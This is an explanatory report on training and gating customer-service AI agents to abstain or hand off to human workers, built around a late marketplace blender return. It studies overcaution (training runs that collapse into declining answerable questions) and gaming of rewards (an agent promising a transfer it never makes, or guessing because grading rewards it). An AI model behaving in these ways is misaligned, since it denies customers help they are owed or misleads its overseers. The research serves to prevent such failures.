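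This measure detects unstable answers, so it misses errors that the model makes consistently. If the agent reads the shop's return article and writes ten replies, all ten will probably give the 30-day limit, and the entropy will be zero even if that limit is wrong. Writing ten replies also takes about ten times as much computation as writing one.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested semantic entropy on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its AUROC averaged about 0.53 across ten models, barely better than chance. Semantic entropy was designed to detect invented facts, and they included it only as a comparison for their own method. Still, the result suggests that it may work poorly for a shop whose main problem is gaps in its help pages.

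### What a help article changes

When a service agent answers from a help article, high confidence may mean only that it has read the article correctly. The article also has to be current and cover the customer's case. For a faithful reply, the probability of a correct answer is roughly:

P(correct) = P(the article's rule holds for this case) × P(the agent reads it correctly)

In the blender case, suppose the agent reads the 30-day rule correctly with probability 0.99, and 85% of marketplace sellers apply the same rule. The reply is then right with probability 0.84, below the threshold of 0.90. Token probabilities, P(True) and repeated replies may all reflect only the 0.99 probability that the agent read the rule correctly.

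An outdated article causes the same problem. If the shop extended its return period to 60 days last week but left the old page online, the agent will find a clear statement of the 30-day limit and repeat it fluently. Nothing in the wording shows that the page is out of date.

A high retrieval score does not show that an article applies to the customer's case. A common method converts the question and each article into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and calculates their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. "Can I return my blender after 40 days?" will score high against an article headed "Returning your purchase", regardless of who sold the blender or the article's date. The score helps find articles on the same subject, but that is not enough to rely on them. A better way to check the date and the seller is to have ordinary code outside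 the model look them up in the article's records and the order.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated a similar score between each of their questions and the Wikipedia articles that a search returned for it. The score had almost no correlation (0.034) with how often GPT-4o answered correctly. But GPT-4o did not read the articles, so this shows only that the existence of similar text is a poor predictor of what a model can answer from memory.

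Access to search can also make a model less likely to abstain when a question is unanswerable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 general-knowledge questions, about half of them unanswerable. Search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. On the unanswerable ones, the reported average rate of abstention, which included requests for clarification, fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

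Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it, a small difference, especially since the language model grading the replies agreed with human graders only 84% of the time. The results give no reason to expect search to make a model abstain when it should, but they are only weak evidence that it makes most models much worse at this.

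The models did worst on questions with missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. They abstained or asked for clarification on 27.7% of these questions without search and 22.0% with it. A customer-service agent faces the same problem when a customer writes "my blender" and the account shows two.

Xie and colleagues also found that models abstained more often when the search results contained negative evidence, meaning text that indicates the question has no answer. A shop's agent may therefore behave better if a help page states "These terms do not cover marketplace sellers" than if the page never mentions them.

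### Whether confidence drives abstention

Kadavath and colleagues showed that researchers can extract a useful confidence score from a model, but not that the model relies on anything like it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues set out to test whether it does.

Researchers first recorded each model's confidence with no option to abstain, and GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Abstaining on more than half the questions raised its accuracy on those it answered from 63.7% to 69.1%.

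GPT-4o's earlier confidence predicted its abstentions better than the difficulty or wording of the questions did. It abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. DeepSeek did so at 74% and Gemma at 38%. These are correlations, and not very strong ones. On a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement, confidence alone scored 0.11 for GPT-4o. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

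To get causal evidence, they changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, and calculated the average difference between the two sets in Gemma's activations, the numbers that pass between the model's layers. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma answered 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any change, 7.0% when they added the difference, and 66.5% when they subtracted it.

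This shows that activity along that direction can cause Gemma to answer or abstain. It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in the answer. The researchers built it from the difference between answering and abstaining, so it could equally represent a general tendency to answer. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of questions to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so even when it answered the fewest, it was not very good at choosing which ones to answer.

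Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how confidence affected abstention. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which largely determines whether Gemma abstains, so the 67% figure is not enough to establish what the direction represents.

In the last part of the study, the researchers told each model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, so the instruction had a causal effect, but the models did not follow it exactly. At a measured confidence of 80%, a model should answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, and Gemma at about 54%. DeepSeek came much closer, at about 76%.

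If a shop set a 90% threshold, the line fitted to GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that the model would abstain in more than half of cases even when its measured confidence was 100%. Gemma at first abstained too rarely. With the wording used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced 100% abstention at a threshold of 100%. A company that writes a threshold into its prompt needs to test that exact wording on the model it uses.

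### Whether models detect a gap and answer anyway

Some researchers claim that models know when they do not know, but fail to say so. The evidence comes mainly from unanswerable questions, and much of it relies on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict, for example, whether a question has an answer. This requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and a company that rents its model from a provider usually lacks that access.

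In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied five open reasoning models from the R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Such models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave them mathematics problems with flaws such as a missing number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On 284 such problems, R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the lowest rate of correct abstention, at 16.9%, and Qwen3-14B the highest, at 54.2%. In the other cases, the models either invented what was missing, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

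The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had reached the length limit, the model could reply "I don't know" when interrupted. The models could also often explain correctly why a problem was unanswerable, but the request for an explanation had already revealed that it was. The explanation a model gives also may not be the reason it abstains.

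Probes trained on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems gave similar evidence. By the end of the model's reasoning, most of the probes distinguished the two with over 80% accuracy. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect what the model had already written. If the model has written that a number is missing, its activations will also contain that information.

When the probe indicated an unanswerable problem, the researchers' system ended the reasoning early and inserted an instruction that banned assumptions and required "I don't know" if information was missing. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, correct abstention rose from 21.1% to 73.9%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 69.7% to 67.3%. Without the instruction, correct abstention reached only 43.5%, and invented answers became more common. The experiment shows that a well-timed instruction changes what the model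 does, but the researchers never altered the signal read by the probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether that signal normally influences the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that affect whether it answers or says it does not know. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The questions included some with no known answer, some about a passage that did not contain the answer, and some that required several documents, one of which had been removed. The questions about a passage are the most similar to a customer asking about marketplace sellers when the help page does not cover them.

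Before the model wrote its first word, the researchers compared the raw scores of its most likely answering token and its most likely abstaining token. They call the difference the commit-abstain margin, and it is positive when the answering token scores higher. This evidence is also correlational. The margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

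To find which components cause the model to answer or abstain, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin in favour of answering on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. This identified a small set of influential components, a median of 5.2% of the total. Components that promoted answering were generally in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the influence towards abstention comes late and is often too weak to overcome the model's tendency to answer.

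Strengthening the abstention components by up to three times reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised abstention on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so it largely exchanged one error for the other. On the paper's account, removing the components that promoted answering should have increased abstention, but it mainly made the models answer questions they had previously abstained on.

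A small classifier given the contributions of these components was right in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the margin. A classifier of the same size given other, randomly chosen components did no better than the margin. The models therefore contain usable information about unanswerable questions that their own choices do not fully reflect.

That is narrower than knowing when an answer is wrong. Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma's activations to predict whether its answers to factual questions would be correct, with an AUROC of only 0.59. All the evidence from internal activity comes from open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so it may not hold for the larger models that companies can rent.

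A probe might detect that the help page does not cover the blender if the agent has looked up the order and the page explicitly covers only the shop's own goods, because the mismatch is then in the text. Without the order, the text describes an ordinary late return, so the agent would have to look up the order before any confidence signal could reveal that the blender came from another seller.

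## Training a model to abstain instead of guess

A model can have usable information about a gap in its knowledge and still answer, because its training rewarded answering. Developers can change what the training rewards by showing the model examples of saying "I don't know", scoring an abstention above a wrong answer, or scoring the confidence that the model reports. These methods can reduce wrong answers sharply, but they usually also make the model decline questions it could have answered, and some training runs produce a model that declines everything.

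### Why ordinary scoring favours guessing

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this produces errors even if every statement in the text is true, because some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

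Developers then train the model further to make its replies more reliable. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after this stage because of how tests are graded. Their first premise is that when answers are marked only right or wrong, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions and its best guess on each has a 20% chance of being right. At one point per correct answer, a model that always guesses scores about 20 points and gives about 80 wrong answers, while a model that always abstains scores zero.

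The second premise is that developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". If both premises hold, developers end up favouring models that guess.

Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence threshold the tester wants. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

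p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table shows what happens to the 20% guess.

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Expected score of the 20% guess | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain grading) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −7.0 | 0 |

This is the cost rule in another form. If a handoff costs a shop $6 and an error costs $60, a correct answer saves $6 compared with a handoff, and a wrong answer costs $54 more than a handoff. The ratio of $54 to $6 is 9, which is the penalty for a threshold of 0.90.

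*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the argument, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but it ranks second because its accuracy is slightly lower. The paper recommends stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can adjust to it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, which makes such a test less like ordinary use, but a company can state one in its agent's instructions.

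### How far the argument holds

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies only to tests that give no points for abstaining. In a customer-service test, the correct outcome can be a transfer, and an agent that guesses instead loses the point. Plain grading also favors neither guessing nor abstaining when the model has no chance of being right, because both score zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories don't account for hedged replies or for some errors being more harmful than others. Their definition of an error also excludes questions whose meaning depends on something outside the prompt, such as which of two blenders a customer means.

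The claim that benchmark scores steer development is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Kalai and colleagues examined how benchmarks award points but did not measure how much those points influenced developers' decisions. Developers evidently care about more than accuracy, since OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and the company released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

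A training experiment provides better evidence that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. This supports the causal claim for a small model rewarded directly with its score. Benchmarks influence commercial models less directly, and GPT-4o still abstained on more than half of the questions when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the option.

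Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list grading as one of four causes of invented answers, alongside mathematical limits, gaps and errors in training data, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy. They prove that, for any collection of models that a computer could list, there is some task on which every model gives at least one wrong output, and they conclude that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI's summary of the grading argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects that conclusion because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

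Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. The proof treats every output that differs from the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". A shop has good reason to separate "I don't know" from a wrong answer, because it can still pass a declined question to a worker.

### Fine-tuning on questions the model gets wrong

The simplest training method is to find questions that the model cannot answer and teach it to reply "I don't know" to them. R-Tuning, a method from 2024, is based on this idea. In the version that Wei and colleagues tested, the model answers each training question 256 times. If every answer is wrong, the researchers replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". Otherwise they keep the correct answer. They then fine-tune the model, adjusting it to make the replies in the data more likely.

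For a shop, a record might contain the question "How long does this marketplace seller accept returns?", a count of 0 correct answers in 256, and the target reply "I don't know." A record for the same question about the shop's own goods, with 250 correct answers in 256, would keep the target reply "30 days."

The cut-off in this version is lenient because one correct answer in 256 keeps a question in the "answer" group. The model therefore learns to answer some questions that it almost always gets wrong. A shop with a 90% threshold could instead relabel every question that the model gets right less than 90% of the time.

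Wei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. Without access to search results, Qwen2.5 7B answered 22.7% of questions correctly and 61.4% wrongly before fine-tuning. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers to 11.3%, but it also reduced correct ones to 9.8%, and the model abstained on the remaining 79%. For Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 33.5% and correct ones from 32.1% to 19.9%.

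Fine-tuning both models only on correct answers, with no "I don't know" examples, gave worse results. Llama's wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%. Wei and colleagues suggest that training a model to state facts it had not already learned teaches it to give answers beyond its knowledge. A shop that fine-tunes its agent on human workers' past replies could cause the same problem, because the workers often looked up details that the agent cannot access.

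Fine-tuning can also prepare a model for the reward-based methods described below. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* that carefully using examples of abstention before reward training can lead the model to abstain on a larger share of unanswerable questions.

### Preference pairs

A preference pair contains one situation and two replies, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the model so that the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one. For the customer with the marketplace blender, the better reply would be "I don't know this seller's terms, so I am transferring you", with a call to the transfer tool. The worse reply would be "No, returns close after 30 days." The data must also include the reverse case, in which the blender came from the shop itself and the transfer is the worse reply. Otherwise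 the model can satisfy every pair by always transferring.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with their own method, in which the model reads a mathematics problem, its correct answer and two attempted solutions. The model learns to write a short comparison and state whether one attempt is more trustworthy, both are good or both are bad. The idea is that a model that can recognise poor reasoning in others' solutions will also notice it in its own.

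They tested the models on AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that includes many with no adequate answer. The results for OLMo 3 32B, with no instruction about abstaining in the prompt, were:

| Training | Abstained when it should have | Abstentions that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 50.7% | 90.3% |
| The same with DPO | 46.7% | 90.5% |
| Comparing pairs of solutions | 51.6% | 91.2% |

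DPO did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, and learning to compare solutions helped by only about one point. The comparison method helped more with a 14-billion-parameter model that then received further training in mathematics, adding 5.6 points to the F1 score, which combines the two measures in the table. Because the training problems were all mathematical, the results are weak evidence about pairs that directly contrast a guess with an abstention.

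### Separate rewards for correct, wrong and "I don't know"

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a program gives each one a reward. Wei and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of replies to the same question. The program calculates each reply's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the reply's reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's rewards vary. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

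TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention such as "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group that consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer −1, so training makes the model more likely to abstain. If both received −1, neither would be better than average and the model would learn nothing from them.

With these rewards, an abstention scores above the group average whenever the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. The method therefore aims to make the model abstain when its chance of answering correctly is below 50%. The table shows average results on the four quiz sets when the models could read search results, the setting closest to an agent with help articles.

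| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompt only | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| R-Tuning | 37.7% | 35.6% | 26.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| TruthRL | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

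For Llama, training with TruthRL instead of the right-or-wrong reward lowered correct answers by about 8 points and wrong answers by 29. That is a good trade, but about 30% of the answers the model did give were still wrong. If a handoff costs $6 and an error costs $60, TruthRL would cost about $13.50 per question and the right-or-wrong reward about $28.60, while handing off every question would cost $6. These quiz questions are much harder for small models than routine delivery questions should be, but the comparison shows why a company needs to know the error rate on its own cases and not only the improvement from training.

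In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) introduce Reinforced Hesitation, a training method that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and an adjustable −λ for a wrong answer. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). They turned to training because 11 leading models hardly ever abstained when the prompt merely stated a penalty.

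They trained Qwen3.5 4B on difficult competition mathematics with several penalties. The table's last column applies the shop's prices to their results and counts every unanswered question as a handoff.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | About 0% | $6.84 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% | $4.12 |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | $3.71 |

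The mild penalty produces most of the saving and lowers correct answers by only one point. The penalty of 10 is the cheapest at the shop's prices, but compared with the mild penalty it loses almost 25 points of correct answers to avoid 3.5 points of wrong ones. If handoffs cost more than the shop assumes, for example because customers are queueing, the model trained with the mild penalty becomes cheaper.

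Each penalty required a separate model. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single model with varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. This seriously limits the method for a shop where some errors cost much more than others, because a penalty fixed in training suits only errors of one cost.

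### Rewards for accurate confidence

Another approach trains the model to answer every question and to state how likely its answer is to be right. The company chooses the threshold later. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, recommend rewarding correct answers and adding a score for the stated confidence c:

1 − (Y − c)²

Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An agent that states a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.99 if its answer is correct and 0.19 if it is wrong.

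Under this formula, known as the Brier score, a model's expected score is highest when it states the true probability that its answer is right. Suppose the 30-day reply about the marketplace blender has a 0.85 probability of being right. The expected score is 0.8725 if the model states 0.85, 0.85 if it claims certainty, and 0.75 if it states 0.5.

One trained model can then work with several thresholds, such as 0.90 for returns, 0.60 for dishwashers and 0.70 when the queue is long. It would also supply the accuracy figure that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuned model generated without basis when the prompt omitted it.

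The experimental evidence is mixed. In tests on small language models, Che and colleagues report that this training raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. But Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained to state its confidence matched Reinforced Hesitation only when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty, Reinforced Hesitation scored higher, especially when the penalty was large. Better calibration does not help if the model's stated confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

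Li and colleagues object that stating a confidence level takes extra time and often ends in a warning that the user cannot act on. This criticism is fair when an assistant shows its confidence to the user, but a service agent can keep it hidden and use it to decide whether to send the answer or transfer the case.

### Collapse into constant abstention

A model that always says "I don't know" never gives a wrong answer, so penalizing errors can train it to abstain too often. In the 1,000 past cases used earlier to explain confidence scores, the agent's drafts were correct in 770 cases and wrong in 230. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, answering everything scores 770 − 230 × 9 = −1,300 points, while abstaining on everything scores 0. The best available policy is to answer only the 400 cases in the highest confidence group, which scores 372 − 28 × 9 = 120. Of the 1,420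 points this policy gains over answering everything, 1,300 can be gained simply by always abstaining, and only 120 depend on choosing the right cases to answer.

Che and colleagues explain why training can get stuck with the model answering no questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, so it starts to decline easy questions too. The strength of each update depends on a × (1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Once the model rarely answers, training produces little evidence that answering an easy question would earn points.

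Developers usually add a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that, in their setting, this pull contains the same shrinking factor, so it weakens just when it is needed. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer who watches only the reward will see steady improvement while the model answers fewer and fewer questions. It is safer to track the share of questions answered as well.

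GRPO can also cancel the effect of the penalty's size, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose 15 of the 16 replies in a group are "I don't know". If the remaining reply is a correct answer, its advantage is about +3.9. If it is wrong, its advantage is about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Training then encourages the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose the penalty to require 90%.

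*KARL* (2026), a study of reward training for factual questions, describes a similar trap with the ordinary rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining has a positive advantage in every such group, so the model can settle on it before finding the correct answers it is capable of giving. Once all the replies in a group are abstentions, their rewards are identical and learning stops.

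Some models do collapse into abstaining too often during training. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took less than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on all of them. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones.

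That recovery shows that heavy abstention midway through a run is not always permanent. Wei and colleagues used GRPO with the same +1, 0 and −1 rewards as the runs described in *KARL*, and their models kept answering more than half of the quiz questions when they had search results. Che and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rest on simplifying assumptions that an ordinary language model does not meet. Their theory describes a real danger, but it cannot predict which training runs will fail.

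### Needless abstention and new kinds of question

A developer can make a model more or less cautious, short of collapse, by changing the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues tried three values for this reward while keeping +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The thresholds in the table follow from those rewards, and the results are for CRAG questions.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
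|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from 0 to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong ones by 3.6 points. So about 63% of the lost answers were correct, which is between the two thresholds, as the cost rule predicts. Whether those abstentions were needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. They probably were needless for a homework website, but a shop with a 90% threshold would want the agent to hand off a question that it gets right 63% of the time.

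Jha and colleagues likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can reduce wrong answers considerably without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

A company also needs to know whether the trained behaviour carries over to questions unlike those in training. Wei and colleagues trained their models on factual questions and then tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 83.0% of them before R-Tuning, but afterwards it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%.

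Fine-tuning on the correct quiz answers without the "I don't know" examples also reduced the score to 16.3%, and the model never abstained. Most of the drop in the mathematics score therefore seems to come from fine-tuning on quiz answers. R-Tuning also made the model decline problems that it might otherwise have got wrong.

The model trained with TruthRL kept its ability and solved 84.6% of the mathematics problems, which Wei and colleagues count as good generalisation. But it abstained on only 2.7% of them and got 12.7% wrong, whereas it had abstained on 84.5% of the hardest CRAG questions. Abstention seems to transfer better between similar subjects. Reinforced Hesitation showed the same trade-off on a second set of medical exam questions that the model had not seen in training.

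Whether a model abstains also depends on whether the prompt tells it to. Li and colleagues tested each model with and without an explicit instruction to abstain when appropriate. On questions that called for abstention, a 14-billion-parameter model without their extra training abstained 59.5% of the time with the instruction and 38.7% without it. Their training method did not remove this dependence. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with it abstained 63.7% of the time with the instruction and 51.6% without it, a wider gap than after plain fine-tuning (56.0% and 50.7%). They also found that reward training for abstention mainly strengthened the behaviour when the prompt asked for it. A shop that trains its agent to abstain should therefore keep the instruction in the prompt and repeat its tests whenever someone rewrites the prompt.

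### From "I don't know" to a transfer

The training results above come from factual quizzes, mathematics, logic puzzles and medical exams. The questions had known answers, no customers were involved, and the models had at most 32 billion parameters. None of these experiments trained a model to hand a case to a human worker. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's fine-tuning on the cost rule came closer, but it did not use customer-service cases.

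Mohamadi and colleagues used abstention to pass questions on, but only to other models. The most cautious model answered first, and each "I don't know" sent the question to a less cautious one. On competition mathematics, this chain answered 90.0% of questions correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. The other 10.0% were wrong rather than unanswered because the last model had learned to answer everything. Stopping one model earlier left 88.5% correct, 6.9% wrong and 4.6% unanswered. A shop could send the unanswered questions to its workers.

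Asking the same model again is riskier. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised correct answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%, but it also raised wrong answers from about 3% to 7%. A shop whose software retries whenever the agent abstains will turn some justified handoffs into wrong answers.

The same rewards could be adapted to a simulated shop, with +1 for resolving the case correctly, 0 for calling the transfer tool and −9 for a wrong answer. The program that assigns the rewards would have to check the log of tool calls, because an agent scored only on its words could avoid the penalty by promising a transfer that it never made. Each clarifying question would need a small penalty, or the agent could learn to keep asking them.

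Training data should label a request for handoff whenever company rules require a manager's approval, even if the model can accurately predict the manager's decision. R-Tuning can miss these requests because it selects questions to decline by checking how often the model is wrong. If managers grant 99% of requests for a late return, a model that predicts "granted" is nearly always right, so R-Tuning would teach it to grant them.

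Help articles also change more often than a company retrains its model. If every training example about marketplace returns ends in a transfer, the agent may learn to transfer any question that mentions a marketplace seller. It would keep doing so after the shop published an article with the sellers' terms. To teach the agent to base its decision on the available articles, the company could train it on the same customer question twice, once with an article that answers it and once without.

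Service logs could supply many of these examples, but a past transfer alone is a poor label because the customer may have asked for a person, or the earlier agent may have given up too soon. A better approach is to have the current agent draft a reply to the old case, then label the case by comparing that draft with what the worker eventually told the customer. The comparison has to use the policy that applied on that date. A sample of the workers' answers also needs checking, because an agent trained on a worker's mistake will repeat it.

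## Rules and checks outside the model that force a handoff

Training can make a model abstain more often, but whether it abstains still depends on the model's own output, which can change with the prompt or the subject. A company can also use software outside the model to withhold a reply, block a tool call or transfer the case, regardless of what the model outputs.

A prompt can tell the agent to hand off when the help pages do not cover the question, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. The model cannot override a separate program that compares the seller on the order with the sellers an article covers and transfers the case when they differ. However, the program catches only the situations that someone wrote a check for. Some outside checks also use a language model, for example to judge whether the customer approved a refund. The company can be sure that such a check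 runs every time, but its result may be wrong.

### The blender question in a full pipeline

The table follows the question about the 40-day-old marketplace blender through one possible pipeline.

| Step | What the software does | Result for the blender |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and authority rules | Transfers requests reserved for people, such as exceptions to the return period | The customer only asks whether a return is possible, so the case continues |
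| Retrieval check | Compares the article's scope and date with the order | The article covers only the shop's own goods, so the software hands off |
| Draft answer | Has the model write a reply without sending it | "No, returns close after 30 days" |
| Support check | Compares the draft with the article | The article gives 30 days, so the draft passes |
| Confidence threshold | Withholds drafts that score below 0.90 | A score of 0.85 stops the draft, but 0.99 lets it through |

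The case should end at the second step. The last three rows show what happens if nobody has recorded which sellers the article covers. The support check then approves the draft because it tests only whether the article contains the claim, not whether the article applies to this order. The confidence score may also miss this problem if it reflects only how well the model read the article.

A draft that passes every step goes to the customer. If the customer can supply the missing detail, such as which of two blenders they mean, the agent asks for it. Otherwise the software calls the transfer tool itself.

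*Evidence-in-the-Loop* describes a similar pipeline in a financial company's live customer service. A language model sorts each request into one of seven categories, and code diverts requests on topics that company policy blocks. The system then searches the help articles while a separate program applies business rules to the customer's account data. If a rule matches, the software adds it to the evidence the model uses to choose between an answer, a clarifying question and a handoff. The rule doesn't produce a reply directly, because rules that do so tend to fire wrongly when account data is unreliable.

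After launch, reviewers judged 89.5% of 1,508 sessions correct, compared with 79.0% of the same number of sessions in an older system that only searched and answered. The company did not assign customers to the two systems at random, and it did not measure the accuracy of handoffs separately. The comparison is therefore encouraging for the whole pipeline but provides little evidence about its handoff rules.

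### An instruction in the prompt and a gate on the reply

The easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the prompt telling the model to abstain when it lacks evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with a hard gate, a program that withholds a reply when the evidence for it looks too weak. The test used 50 factual questions, ten of each of five kinds: those with an answer in the supplied text, those without one, those on which two sources contradicted each other, those where the text was on the right subject but lacked the answer, and unanswerable ones where the prompt demanded a confident reply.

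The gate combines three scores between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three replies to the same question, P is the similarity between the replies to the original question and to a reworded version, and C is the share of the reply's content words that appear in the supplied text. The gate withholds the reply when the support deficit S is above 0.55:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

The table shows the share of the 50 questions that got a wrong or unsupported answer.

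| Model | No safeguard | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that neither safeguard is sufficient alone, but these results only weakly support combining them. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for the two stronger models and prevented one error in 50 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gate withheld no correct answers, whereas the instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline one of the ten answerable questions.

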